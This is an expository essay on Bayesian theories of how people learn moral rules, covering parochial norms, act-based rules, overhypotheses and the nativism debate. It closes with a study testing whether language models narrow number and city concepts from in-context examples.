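Nichols also uses the size principle to explain why some rules, which Partington and colleagues call parochial norms, apply only to certain people. They give the example of the Mbuti, who according to the anthropologist Colin Turnbull thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers. Most cases are more ordinary, such as the rule that only cashiers may take money out of the register.

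Psychologists have usually explained parochial norms by some form of group bias. On this view, as soon as children think of people as a group, they assume that the group's habits are rules that apply only to its members. When Roberts and colleagues told children about two imaginary groups, Hibbles who eat red berries and Glerks who eat purple ones, most said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat red berries.

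A rule for Hibbles alone covers fewer people than a rule for everyone, so the size principle offers another explanation. Unlike group bias, it predicts that the size of the group should affect how people read the rule, even when the examples are the same. If Hibbles are a fifth of the population and the rule binds everybody, it is a suspicious coincidence that all four rule-breakers are Hibbles. If nearly everyone is a Hibble, it is unsurprising. Partington and colleagues tested this by changing the sizes of the candidate rules while keeping the number of examples fixed. The word-learning experiments had done the reverse. An earlier conference paper, *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, reported an experiment of this kind with adults.

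In the 2023 study, 480 adults recruited online saw an island with about 100 inhabitants. The target group made up 20, 50, 80 or 100 percent of the inhabitants, depending on the condition. About 35 percent of each group wore a ribbon, so ribbons were equally common in both. With 20 Glerks and 80 Hibbles, for example, 7 Glerks and 28 Hibbles wore one. A video then labelled each of four ribbon-wearing members of the target group "against the rule". Participants judged whether other individuals with ribbons were also breaking the rule: another member of the target group, a member of the other group, and a purple, spiky visitor called a Zorg. They then repeated the task with hats.

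Partington and colleagues used a strict size-principle learner with equal priors, and the last column gives its prediction for the other group.

| Target group's share of the island | Applied the rule to the target group | Applied it to the visitor | Applied it to the other group | Strict learner, other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 42% | 28% | under 1% |
| 50% | 87% | 48% | 39% | 6% |
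| 80% | 92% | 53% | 48% | 29% |
| 100% | 83% | 72% | 71% | 50% |

People extended the rule beyond the target group less when that group was smaller. Among those who stated a rule in their own words, 30 percent gave one that applied to everybody ("no hats allowed") when the target group was a fifth of the island, compared with 50 percent when it was four fifths. These two versions had the same two groups and equally common ribbons, so a bias triggered by the mere existence of groups can't explain the difference. Weak sampling can't explain it either, because under weak sampling the size of a group has no effect.

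However, people responded to group size far less than the theory predicts. The parochial rule's size is the target group's share of the population, so four examples favour it by 625 to 1 when that share is 20 percent and by about 2.4 to 1 when it is 80 percent. Going from 80 to 20 percent should therefore change the odds by a factor of 256. In people's answers, the odds that the rule covered the other group changed by a factor of about 2.4.

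Partington and colleagues conclude that people follow the Bayesian procedure but start with a prior in favour of inclusive rules. Learners must have some prior of this sort, because one who gave every conceivable rule the same prior would decide that the new rule forbade ribbons only to the four islanders in the video. But no single prior fits the averages in the table. To produce them, a strict learner would have to favour the inclusive rule by about 2.4 to 1 when the target group is the whole island, 10 to 1 when it is half, and roughly 240 to 1 when it is a fifth.

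The averages make more sense if they combine two kinds of people. If 28 percent of participants apply any rule to everyone and the rest are strict learners with equal priors, the predicted figures for the other group are 28, 32, 49 and 64 percent, against the observed 28, 39, 48 and 71. This is a rough reconstruction, and other mixtures might fit as well, but individuals varied in much the same way in the experiments on generalizing along one dimension.

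People apparently expect a new rule to apply to everyone but to cover only their actions. They extended the island rules to outsiders more readily than the size principle allows, but after a single violation they read an invented rule as not covering omissions, a reading at least as narrow as the size principle would suggest.

### When children join in

Partington and colleagues gave the 20 and 80 percent versions to 120 children aged five to eight, over video calls. The seven- and eight-year-olds behaved somewhat like the adults. They confined the rule to the target group in 33 percent of scorable trials when the group was a minority and 18 percent when it was a majority. The five- and six-year-olds did so in 8 percent and 15 percent, which is if anything the opposite pattern. They applied the rule to everyone in about 60 percent of trials, whatever the size of the group.

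The younger children did better when the experimenter asked them to put the rule into words. Across all ages, 45 percent of the rules that children stated were parochial when the violators came from the minority, and 31 percent when they came from the majority. In ten of the 198 answers that stated a recognizable rule, the child gave an even narrower rule, which applied only to certain members of the group. This is close to the rule that would follow from applying the size principle strictly.

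The evidence from children is weaker than the evidence from adults. Group size had no reliable overall effect on children's judgments, and the difference between older and younger children appeared only when the researchers split the sample by age to examine an interaction. The researchers also discarded 22 percent of the children's trials because the child hadn't applied the rule to the target group.

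The same three researchers had earlier published a meta-analysis of studies of how children learn new norms, *Is children's norm learning rational?* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2021). It covered 1,369 children aged 4 to 13. They objected that psychologists had been measuring bias by comparing children's answers with random guessing. If all the examples a child sees come from one group, a parochial rule really is more probable, so a child who infers it more than half the time isn't showing bias. The meta-analysis found that the children's answers were suitably sensitive to the evidence they saw.

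Ribbons and hats have no moral significance, and breaking the island rules harmed no one. Partington and colleagues think learners may well have different priors for rules about harm. They cite Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012), which suggests that young children apply moral norms to everyone but conventional norms only to their own group.

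## Is the preference for act-based rules learned from the examples or brought to them?

Participants in the 2016 experiments read an invented rule as act-based after a single violation. The size principle can't easily explain why one example was enough, so they seem to have favoured act-based rules before they saw it. A very large difference in size between the two candidate rules could also explain the result, but then the other rules people had learned beforehand shouldn't matter, and Ayars and Nichols found that they do.

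Their explanation is that most of the rules people learn are act-based, so people come to expect the next one to be act-based too. This expectation is an overhypothesis, a term they take from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who illustrated it in 1955 with bags of marbles. Suppose you have opened several bags and found that the marbles in each are all one colour, but the colour differs from bag to bag. If you then draw one red marble from a new bag, you'll guess that the rest are red, although a single marble would normally be poor evidence about a whole bag.

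In *Rational Rules*, Nichols uses the size principle to explain how people conclude that a particular rule is act-based. He uses an overhypothesis, a generalization about what rules are usually like, to explain how they come to expect a new rule to be act-based. On this view people bring the preference to each new rule, but they learned it from earlier ones. A child should therefore need more examples to learn each of her first few rules than to learn her fiftieth.

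### Counting earlier rules

The simplest learner of this kind assumes that some fixed share of all rules is act-based and estimates the share from the rules she has met. If she starts with no opinion about the share, then after meeting *a* act-based rules and *b* outcome-based ones, the probability that the next rule is act-based is

(a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

After learning four act-based rules and no outcome-based ones, she gives the next rule a 5 in 6 chance of being act-based, or odds of 5 to 1. If the outcome-based rule covers twice as many cases, one violation doubles the odds to 10 to 1, which makes her 91 percent sure that the rule is act-based. So a modest amount of experience is enough to explain the 2016 result.

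It is harder to explain why such a learner would ever change her mind. An adult who has met 300 act-based rules has odds of 301 to 1 in favor of act-based rules, and three outcome-based rules would only lower them to about 75 to 1. If adults pooled all the rules they had met, teaching them three outcome-based rules in a laboratory would have almost no effect.

People might instead expect rules to come in systems, such as those of a household, a sport or a workplace, each with its own character. Suppose a learner thinks that nine systems in ten are "act-heavy", with 95 percent act-based rules, and that the tenth is "outcome-heavy", with 5 percent. The table compares her with a learner who pools the rules from all systems and has met 18 act-based rules. It gives the probability that a new rule is act-based, before any violation of that rule and after one violation in which somebody caused the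 outcome. The size ratio is 2 throughout.

| Rules taught just before | Pooling learner, no violation yet | Pooling learner, one violation | Learner who expects systems, no violation yet | Learner who expects systems, one violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95% | 97% | 86% | 92% |
| three act-based | 96% | 98% | 95% | 97% |
| one outcome-based | 90% | 95% | 34% | 51% |
| three outcome-based | 83% | 90% | 5% | 10% |

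Both learners start out confident that a new rule is act-based, and both become less confident after seeing rules based on outcomes. But the learner that expects systems loses almost all of that confidence after three outcome-based rules.

In the first of Ayars and Nichols's three studies, participants learned either three outcome-based rules or three act-based rules, and then learned a new one. Those who had learned the outcome-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule prohibited allowing its outcome. That could be because their estimate of the share had shifted, as in the table. Or learning the outcome-based rules may have made them realize for the first time that a rule can cover letting something happen.

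In the second study, one group learned a single outcome-based rule and the other learned three, so everyone had seen that a rule could be outcome-based. The group that learned three was still more likely to think the new rule was outcome-based. If learners only needed to be alerted to that possibility, the first rule should have given them most of the benefit. Three reminders may work better than one, so the study makes the attention explanation less plausible but doesn't exclude it.

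The studies show that people adjust their expectations to the kind of rule they have been meeting. The direction of this shift fits both learners in the table, but its size would distinguish them. Adults already know a great many rules, so a sizeable shift in them would favour the learner who expects systems. It would also mean that the participants had learned more about this experimenter's rules than about rules in general. Lewis and Frank's word-learning participants seem to have done something similar when they carried over an expectation about the puppet's words from one trial to the next.

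The third study extended the finding from omissions to accidents. Some participants read examples of strict-liability laws, under which a person is guilty even if he caused the outcome by accident, and others read act-based ones. Those who had read the strict-liability laws were more likely to think a new rule also covered accidents. This manipulation was subtler, since participants weren't learning invented rules one after another.

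It is less clear that examples change what people expect of moral rules. *Wrong or merely prohibited* reports three experiments, with about 400 participants each, on how people see strict-liability crimes. Participants saw these crimes partly as moral violations and partly as breaches of convention, and they judged the rules more arbitrary than the corresponding rules for crimes that require a guilty mind. Someone who reads a few strict-liability laws may therefore learn what regulations are like without changing her expectations about moral rules.

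### The case for an innate bias

Moral nativists such as Mikhail and Dwyer can accept all of these results if they hold that the bias is a starting point. Under the formula for the pooling learner, a learner who began with no opinion and then met 18 act-based rules has odds of 19 to 1 in favor of act-based rules, and will give the same answers from then on as a learner born with those odds and equally firm in them, whatever rules they meet next. So showing that evidence can change the preference doesn't show how it arose. Ayars and Nichols conclude only that the bias "might be acquired" from the preponderance of act-based rules.

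The experiments do count against a hard constraint, which would make the human mind unable to represent or learn some kinds of rule. In Bayesian terms, a hard constraint is a prior of zero, which no number of examples can raise. Millhouse, Ayars and Nichols (2019) looked for such a constraint in *Learnability and moral nativism*, using a type of rule that people almost never meet. It forbids allowing an outcome but not deliberately causing it. They call it a Wilde rule, after a remark often attributed to Oscar Wilde. In the laboratory with the taps, a Wilde rule would forbid walking past a running tap but not deliberately turning one on.

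Wilde rules are a good test because people can easily build them from familiar parts, so a failure to learn them would need explaining. The size principle also gives a clear prediction. If culprits and passers-by are equally common, a Wilde rule covers half as many cases as the outcome-based rule, so each condemned passer-by favours it by 2 to 1. A learner who initially thought the outcome-based rule a hundred times as probable would come to favour the Wilde rule after seven condemned passers-by, but a learner with a hard constraint against Wilde rules never would.

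Millhouse and colleagues found that people were biased against Wilde rules. The bias had a modest effect on learning when participants saw only examples of violations. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the evidence drew their attention to the whole range of possible violations. Millhouse and colleagues conclude that there may be a bias but seems to be no hard constraint. They add that people could have learned the bias against Wilde rules because they had never encountered one.

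That seems right, but a nativist could fairly reply that adults can solve many puzzles no child would pick up unaided, and that working out an experimenter's odd rule is very different from coming to feel that breaking it is wrong. A better test would use children young enough to know few rules. A child with an innate bias should read her first rules as act-based almost at once, while a child still building the overhypothesis should need several examples. This test would be hard to run, because by the time a child can follow the task she has heard "don't!" many times.

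The two camps have worked together on a related expectation, that whatever the rules don't forbid is allowed. Philosophers call this the natural liberty principle. An act-based rule about taps doesn't forbid walking past one, but a learner needs this principle to conclude that walking past is permissible. The reverse assumption, that whatever the rules don't permit is forbidden, is the residual prohibition principle. Mikhail treats natural liberty as part of an innate moral grammar, whereas Nichols thinks learners can infer it from the way people teach rules.

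In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (2023), Stegall, Mikhail, Nichols and colleagues told 80 adults about a farm whose mice have exactly two rules. Half read that mice may visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and half read that mice must not visit those barns. Everybody then rated whether a mouse may visit the green barn, from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible). The average was 1.93 after the two permissions and 5.74 after the two prohibitions. So people switch between the two principles, treating what the rules leave out as forbidden after reading permissions and as allowed after reading prohibitions, and they needed only two rules to do it.

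When 40 other adults read that mice *must* visit the red and yellow barns, they leaned towards thinking that the green barn was allowed, but their average of 4.02 was not reliably above the midpoint of the scale. Four- to six-year-olds drew the opposite conclusion from obligations. Among the children who heard prohibitions, older ones were more likely than younger ones to say that the green barn was okay. A learning account predicts a change with age, but an innate capacity may also mature late, and these were early results from 103 of a planned 120 children. A nativist could even take the adults' switching as support. Chomskyan linguists have held that children choose between innate settings when they hear their parents' language, and the two principles might be such settings.

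The disagreement is narrower than the labels suggest. Lopez (2018), who co-wrote the 2016 paper, defends the same general-purpose learning in *Learning Moral Rules*. But in a reply to a reader, she says that children plausibly have innate social and normative capacities, and she doubts only that they also need innate moral theories.

Lopez's example of how a child might learn that acts are worse than omissions also differs from the learning that the size principle describes. An adult may scold a child more harshly for taking another child's cookie than for refusing to share his own. Both acts break a rule, but the child can learn from the difference in severity. Lopez thinks a few such observations, in a few types of situation, may be enough for the child to infer a general distinction, which is essentially an overhypothesis. This inference relies on richer evidence than a list of violations,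 and the formula 1/|h|ⁿ doesn't represent degrees of wrongness.

### Where the candidate rules come from

A learner can count act-based rules only if she already has the concept of one. The overhypothesis adjusts how probable she finds each type of rule, and the size principle helps her choose among rules of the types she considers, but neither supplies the types. Nichols admits that his theory doesn't explain how children acquire concepts such as agent, intention, cause and wrong, and nativist critics think this leaves out much of what needed explaining. They also object that he shows only how children might learn the distinctions by statistics, which doesn't answer their argument that such learning is improbable given how children actually develop.

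Nichols's defenders can say that every theory of learning starts from some concepts, and that agent and cause are useful far outside morality. Partington and colleagues add that a learner has to limit herself to a few hypotheses, or the calculation would be unmanageable. The labels "Hibble" and "Glerk" limited the hypotheses in their island experiments, but it is less clear what limits them in ordinary life. Experiments on rule learning outside morality have found that people don't always prefer the more specific rule, and sometimes learn whichever rule is more salient. If the same is true of moral rules, part of the preference for act-based rules could come from acts being easier to notice and think about than omissions.

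Critics also think the rules in these experiments are too simple. Ordinary morality includes excuses and justifications, such as self-defence, duress, provocation and honest mistake, as well as duties to rescue and to take care. The size principle can handle some of this. "Don't hit, except in self-defence" covers fewer cases than "don't hit". If one blow in ten is struck in self-defence and adults never complain about those, each complaint favours the rule with the exception by 1.11 to 1, and 22 complaints together favour it by 10 to 1.

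But the same reasoning supports exceptions that nobody wants a child to learn. A child never hears a complaint about a blow that no adult noticed, so the size principle alone also favours "don't hit when an adult is looking". Some children may well learn that rule. Those who don't have presumably understood why they never hear complaints about unnoticed blows, which requires knowing something about how the examples reached them.

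### Omissions that nobody notices

The same gap could also undermine the act-based reading. In her reply to the reader, Lopez says the size principle relies on the learner expecting examples to be random and representative, but adults' complaints may not be. For example, a parent who hears a vase crash may see which child pushed it, but has no reason to notice the sister who saw it wobbling and did nothing. If omissions are hard to see, adults will complain mostly about acts even when their own rule is outcome-based.

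The effect of this is easy to work out. Suppose an outcome-based rule has *m* omissions for every act, and adults comment on an omission only *v* times as often as on an act. Each complaint about an act then favours the act-based rule by

1 + v × m

to 1. With as many passers-by as culprits at the taps (m = 1) and equal attention to both (v = 1), this gives the familiar 2 to 1. If adults notice only one passer-by in ten, it gives 1.1 to 1. Five complaints about culprits, which favoured the act-based rule by 32 to 1 before, now favour it by about 1.6 to 1, and the child would need 37 complaints to get back to 32 to 1.

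A defender of the account could point out that 37 complaints isn't very many over a childhood. If the adults did hold the outcome-based rule, one complaint in eleven would concern an omission, and the chance of hearing 37 in a row about acts would be only 3 percent. So a learner who allows for the gap still reaches the right rule if she hears enough complaints. How many she needs depends on *v*. If adults noticed one passer-by in a hundred, she would need about 350 to bring the chance down to the same 3 percent.

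A learner who ignores the gap treats each complaint as 2-to-1 evidence for the act-based rule and becomes nearly certain of it after a handful. If her parents hold the outcome-based rule, she will be wrong, at least until someone scolds her for an omission. Because people overlook omissions under every rule, she will repeat the mistake and count each instance as evidence about what rules are generally like. Her overhypothesis would then seem to come from a great deal of experience, when most of it came from one fault in the sample.

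People take some account of this. Millhouse and colleagues' participants learned Wilde rules better when the evidence drew attention to the range of possible violations, which suggests that people make more use of missing examples once they see what could have been there. The farm experiment suggests that adults also learn from what a teacher leaves out, if they read two permissions as the complete list. But a parent who shouts "don't!" is only reacting to what she saw, and hasn't chosen what to include the way a teacher setting out the rules of a farm has.

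The premise that most rules are act-based is also open to question. May objects that many everyday wrongs are omissions or careless side effects, such as unanswered emails, missed apologies and forgotten birthdays. If, say, 6 of the 24 rules a child meets covered omissions, the pooling learner's odds that a new rule is act-based would be only 19 to 7. One violation would raise her confidence to 84 percent, compared with 98 percent if all 24 had been act-based.

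Many of May's cases, though, concern only a person's own conduct, so they are not outcome-based in the relevant sense. If you forget a friend's birthday, you have failed in your own duty, but nobody concludes that you must also make sure other people remember their friends' birthdays. To count against the overhypothesis, the rules would have to make people responsible for outcomes that others bring about. Such rules exist, as when a school expects pupils to report bullying, but they are surely much less common than duties to answer emails.

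### Being told the rule

Children don't learn every rule from complaints. As Nichols stresses, adults also state rules outright. But a stated rule isn't a random draw from a set of violations, so it is not obvious how to apply the size principle's likelihood, 1/|h|ⁿ, to it. "Don't leave taps running" is addressed to the child and is about what she does, so she might get the act-based reading from the grammar alone.

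Partington and colleagues notice a similar problem with general statements about groups, such as "Hibbles don't eat red berries". People accept such statements both when nearly every member of a group fits and when only some do, so the statements are hard to turn into a likelihood. Partington and colleagues still think that instruction alone can't explain how children learn rules. Children as young as three have a fairly subtle grasp of rules and sometimes acquire one from a single exposure, although adults don't usually list the people a rule doesn't apply to.

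So the size principle probably matters most at the boundary of a rule the child already knows in outline, where instruction stops. This role is too small for a complete theory of moral learning, but it is the one the act-based reading requires.

May also objects that the evidence in Nichols's account consists mainly of what parents or society count as violations, while people go on changing their moral views long after childhood. His main example is American attitudes towards gay people, which changed across age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations within a few decades, so new generations learning different rules can't explain much of the change. May thinks a larger factor was that people discovered that a daughter or a colleague they already loved or respected was gay, and then had to reconcile this with their disapproval of other gay people. Nichols's account allows rules to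 become more inclusive as people meet new evidence, but the people in May's example were resolving an inconsistency rather than learning from a better sample of violations.

### Whether the narrow reading is justified

Even if children infer act-based rules rationally, the rules might be bad. *Learning social rules* accepts that the participants in the 2016 experiments behaved sensibly, since it is best not to generalize a new concept too far. That approach works for arbitrary rules and for laws. But the post argues that moral rules shouldn't be arbitrary in this way, and that people can ask what a rule is for. They may then find that it fails to serve its purpose in some cases, like a law with a loophole, and improve it. A law that lets men but not women vote, for example, has no purpose that applies only to men, so it is as arbitrary as a law that distinguishes people born on odd and even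 days. The post ends with the question of whether most deontological rules, roughly those that forbid kinds of act whatever the consequences, would survive such questioning.

The rule about taps doesn't serve its purpose very well. If that purpose is to save water or prevent a flood, a passer-by who leaves the tap running defeats it as much as the person who turned it on. A learner who asked about the purpose after one example might settle on the outcome-based rule, even though the size principle favors the narrower act-based one.

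*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* makes a similar argument against the philosophers James Woodward and Peter Railton and the neuroscientist John Allman, who trace moral intuitions to sophisticated learning systems. It argues that philosophers who appeal to their intuitions must still give a reason to trust them, however well the learning works. One of Lopez's readers gives the example of someone in ancient Israel who correctly learns that the law prescribes stoning for certain offences and also comes to believe that the offenders deserve it. The reader asks how she could ever discover that the second belief was false if she had acquired her whole moral sense from her society.

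According to May, Nichols argues that act-based rules serve human aims better because they are easier to follow and enforce. A laboratory can find out who left a tap on, but it would struggle to identify everyone who walked past it, and a worker responsible for every tap in the building would get little else done. May doubts that this supports learning over innateness, since a nativist can say that evolution favoured act-based rules for the same reason. The argument is a respectable defence of the rules, but it would be just as strong if children were born with them.

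## Do language models narrow number and city concepts as examples are added?

Because the size of a norm is hard to measure, the clearest evidence about language models comes from numbers and cities. In the most direct test, Padmanabhan and colleagues gave five models the number game and a new version of it about cities. The models saw the examples only in their prompts, with no further training on them, a setup called in-context learning.

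The researchers tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and three smaller models that anyone can download: Llama-3-8B from Meta, Mistral-7B from Mistral and Gemma-2-9B from Google. They asked about one number or city at a time and each time recorded the model's most probable answer as a yes or a no.

### Building the two games

The number sets came from Bigelow and Piantadosi's dataset, so the researchers could compare the models with people. They used 33 rules, covering odd and even numbers, squares, cubes, primes, last digits, multiples and powers. A set that fits only one rule can't show whether a model prefers the smaller of two rules, so they dropped those sets and kept 146 of the original 255.

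For the city game, they chose the 500 cities whose names appear most often in web text from a database of 48,000. They removed ambiguous names, such as Nice, and swapped in some cities from underrepresented regions. They wrote 18 rules about location, population, wealth and so on. Of the 500 cities, 449 are in the northern hemisphere, 284 are in developed countries, 116 are in Europe and 27 have a team in the NFL, the American football league. They discarded a rule about cities that had hosted the summer Olympics because most models couldn't reliably identify them.

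The researchers wrote 50 lists of four cities and tested the first one, two, three and four cities of each list. Of these 200 sets, 181 fitted at least two rules. Frankfurt and Marseille, for example, are both in Europe, in developed countries and in the northern hemisphere. Each city favours "Europe" over "northern hemisphere" by 449 to 116, or 3.9 to 1, so the pair favours it by 15 to 1. Two more European cities would raise that above 200 to 1.

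Unlike the number sets, the city lists grow one item at a time, but a new city can still rule out a rule that fit the earlier ones. Philadelphia alone fits "cities with an NFL team", but if the next city is Milwaukee, that rule is out and the smallest one left is "North America", with 178 cities. The city game also has no human answers to compare with, only those of a Bayesian model.

### How the study scores an answer

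The researchers compared each model's answers with every rule that fitted the examples, using a standard measure called the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of accepted numbers that belong to the rule, with recall, the share of the rule's numbers that the model accepted. The formula comes down to

F1 = 2 × (accepted numbers that belong to the rule) / (accepted numbers + size of the rule)

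Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64, and from the numbers 1 to 100 a model accepts 2, 4, 8, 16, 24, 32, 48 and 64. Six of those eight are powers of two, and there are seven powers of two in the range, so the F1 score with that rule is 12/15, or 0.80. All eight are even, but there are 50 even numbers in the range, so the F1 score with "even numbers" is only 16/58, or 0.28. The model's answers therefore fit the smaller rule better. Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because if the rule was powers of two, a model that rejected every number would be right about 93 of the 100 numbers but have an F1 score of zero.

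For each list length, Padmanabhan and colleagues report how often the smallest rule beats all the other fitting rules on F1, and the average F1 score with the smallest rule. If both rise as examples accumulate, they take this as a sign that the model is sensitive to suspicious coincidences.

A rise can also come from a model that does the opposite of narrowing, such as one that accepts only the numbers already on the list.

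| Examples | Numbers the model accepts | F1 with the smallest rule (powers of four) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 16, 64 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 16, 64, 4 | 3 | 0.86 |
| 16, 64, 4, 1 | 4 | 1.00 |

The score rises to a perfect 1 while the model accepts more and more numbers, and the smallest rule wins every comparison. A strict size-principle learner with equal priors over the 33 rules starts with a score of 1. After seeing the single example 16, it gives a probability of at least one half only to 1, 4, 16 and 64, which are exactly the powers of four. This is why the study's Bayesian model preferred the smallest rule almost every time. People's preference for that rule grew with the number of examples but stayed somewhat weaker than the Bayesian model's.

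People also don't always choose the smallest of the 33 rules that fits the examples. The numbers 66 and 78 are both multiples of 6, but *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) shows that people largely miss this. The paper starts from Tenenbaum's full Bayesian model, which includes the intervals that the 33 rules leave out. That model's predictions for sets it had not been fitted to correlated with people's answers at 0.66. The correlation rose to 0.81 with a neural network trained to imitate the Bayesian model and then adjusted on people's answers.

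Giving the Bayesian model a better prior hardly helped (0.67). Letting the likelihoods vary as well raised its score to 0.78, but that version had more than half a million adjustable parameters and could in effect change the rules. So a model that answered exactly as people do would sometimes score badly against the smallest rule, and the human scores are a better target than a perfect score.

### The bare question

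In the simplest version, the researchers asked the models essentially the same yes-or-no question that people answered in the original experiment, and gave the models no help.

The models showed little or no narrowing. Their scores were low in both games and mostly didn't rise with more examples. In most cases they did no better than answering at random or saying yes to everything. GPT-4o was a slight exception. It resembled these baselines after one or two examples but improved a little after three or four. After seeing 93, 43, 83 and 53, which lead people to settle on numbers ending in 3, it showed no strong preference for that rule over "odd numbers".

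How often each model answered yes helps explain the low scores. In the table, "examples" marks prompts that also contained worked examples with reasons, and "properties" marks prompts that listed the properties of every number or city involved.

| | Numbers, bare | Numbers, examples | Numbers, properties | Cities, bare | Cities, examples | Cities, properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85% | 59% | 23% | 76% | 98% | 30% |
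| Mistral-7B | 52% | 78% | 79% | 40% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 12% | 68% | 56% | 44% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 38% | 7% | 42% | 51% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 11% | 25% | 85% | 21% | 30% |
| People | 24% | | | | | |
| Bayesian model | 12% | | | 23% | | |

Llama-3-8B answered yes to 85 percent of the number questions, while people answered yes to 24 percent. A model that accepts nearly everything will always fit the broadest rule best. For example, answering yes to all 100 numbers gives an F1 score of 0.67 for "even numbers" and 0.13 for "powers of two".

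The figures from Padmanabhan and colleagues only partly support their description of this yes-bias as common to the models. On numbers, only Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B answered yes more than half the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 4 percent of the time, or for about four numbers per set. GPT-3.5's figure may be low partly because the researchers counted evasive answers, such as that the next number was impossible to predict, as a no.

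Taking only the most probable answer probably also exaggerates the bias. Bazigaran and Sohn found that Llama-3-8B's most probable answers accepted nearly every number for some sets and none for others. These extremes softened when they let the model pick its answers more randomly. If a model's probability of saying yes to 24 falls from 0.9 after one power of two to 0.6 after four, it has narrowed its rule considerably, but its most probable answer is yes both times, so the study can't detect the change.

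The wording may also explain some of the yes answers. If a program "produces cities", the most literal guess is that it can produce any city, and GPT-4o said yes to 85 percent of the bare city questions. "Any city" isn't among the 18 rules, but a learner could reasonably consider it. A few examples should make it unlikely, though, because four Asian cities favour "Asia", which has 111 members, over all 500 cities by about 400 to 1.

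### Models that know the facts

The models might have lacked the relevant facts. A model can't use the rule "cities in the western hemisphere", for example, if it doesn't know that San Francisco is there. To check this, the researchers asked the models about the properties directly. Some questions were about a single item, such as whether 2 is even or whether Kinshasa is a capital, and others were about a set, such as whether 16 and 32 are both divisible by 4. The table gives the average F1 scores.

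| | Single numbers | Sets of numbers | Single cities | Sets of cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Missing knowledge may explain the smaller models' results in the number game. Llama-3-8B scored 0.93 on powers of two but zero on squares and cubes, so it barely knew some of the 33 rules. This doesn't explain GPT-4o's result, because it scored 0.98 on the properties of single numbers and still hardly narrowed when given the bare question. In the city game, all five models scored at least 0.81 on the facts, but none showed a clear narrowing effect. Padmanabhan and colleagues found no relation between what a model knew and how sensitive it was to suspicious coincidences.

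So besides knowing the facts, a learner has to notice that "ends in 3" is a candidate rule and that every example fits it. GPT-4o's score of 0.78 on sets of numbers suggests that this step isn't trivial even when the prompt names the property, although it scored higher on cities, where its bare answers were worse.

### Listing the properties

In another version, the prompt listed the properties of each example and of the number being asked about. If the examples were 64 and 96 and the question was about 49, the prompt listed the properties of 64 (even, a perfect square, a perfect cube, divisible by 4 and 8, and so on), then those of 96 and 49, followed by the usual question. The city version gave each city's hemispheres, latitude, continent and other attributes.

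GPT-4o's scores on numbers now followed people's closely on both measures, rising as examples accumulated. It said yes to 25 percent of the questions, compared with 24 percent for people, and it strongly preferred "numbers ending in 3" after 93, 43, 83 and 53. The other models improved unevenly. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B became much more sensitive in the city game but less so in the number game, and Gemma-2-9B showed no clear pattern. Llama-3-8B's share of yes answers on numbers fell from 85 to 23 percent, about the same as people's, but it often accepted different numbers than people did.

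Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that language models can respond to suspicious coincidences if they have access to the hypotheses. They point out that this access makes the comparison with a Bayesian model fairer, because a Bayesian model also starts with a list of hypotheses and knows which numbers belong to each. On this reading, the language models can weigh the hypotheses when given the property list, but were failing to recall them on their own.

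The list may also give away much of the answer. A model could accept a new number only if it has every listed property that the examples share. For 64 and 96, those properties are being even, divisible by 4 and divisible by 8. 24 has all three and 12 has only two, so the model would accept 24 and reject 12, which is correct for "multiples of 8". It could do this by comparing words in the prompt, without considering how many numbers each rule covers or how many examples it had seen.

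GPT-4o can't have been strictly matching, that is, accepting only numbers that have all the properties the examples share. Any such number belongs to every rule that fits the examples, so the Bayesian model accepts it too. A strict matcher therefore never says yes more often than the Bayesian model. The Bayesian model said yes to 12 percent of the number questions, about half as often as GPT-4o. GPT-4o may still have been matching more loosely. GPT-3.5 looks more like a strict matcher, since it said yes to only 7 percent of the number questions and 6 percent of the city questions. Its answers also fitted the smallest rule best most of the time, but its F1 score with that rule rose only a little on numbers and not at all on cities. You would expect these results from a model that accepts a few safe cases and rejects everything else the rule covers.

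Changing the list would help separate the two explanations. For example, the researchers could have given the model all 33 rules without marking which numbers fit each one, or listed the properties of the examples but not those of the number in question. If GPT-4o still narrowed, that would be better evidence that it weighs rules once it is given them.

This distinction matters for norms. In a comparable prompt about the laboratory with the taps, each incident's description would include whether the person had turned the tap on or only walked past it. But much of the learner's task is to notice that difference and see that it might mark where the rule stops applying.

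### Worked examples

The researchers also tried a prompt that gave no properties for the numbers in question but began with two solved problems. In one, the program had produced 36, 21, 75 and 84, and the answer was that it would also produce 24 because it seemed to be producing multiples of 3. In the other, it had produced 3, 17, 25 and 39, and the answer was that it wouldn't produce 24 because it seemed to be producing odd numbers.

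With this prompt, GPT-4o showed about the same trend as it did with the property list. The weaker models gained less, and on numbers Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B sometimes did no better than with the bare question. Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that the solved problems push a model to use facts it already has, which helps GPT-4o but does little for a model that is often wrong about divisibility. Getting the facts right wasn't always enough, however. On cities, Llama-3-8B scored above 0.8 on the facts, and two of the three solved problems had the answer no, but it still answered yes to 98 percent of the questions with those problems in its prompt.

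The number game is arguably better evidence than the property list because GPT-4o had to supply the properties of numbers such as 16 and 49 itself. Its solved problems don't favour narrow rules either, since only one of the 33 rules fits each of the two lists, leaving no broader rule to reject. The city version is weaker evidence because one of its solved problems teaches the model to prefer a narrower rule over a broader one that also fits. That problem lists Beijing, Riyadh, Karachi and Phnom Penh and rejects Madrid because the program seems to be producing Asian cities, even though all five cities are in the northern hemisphere.

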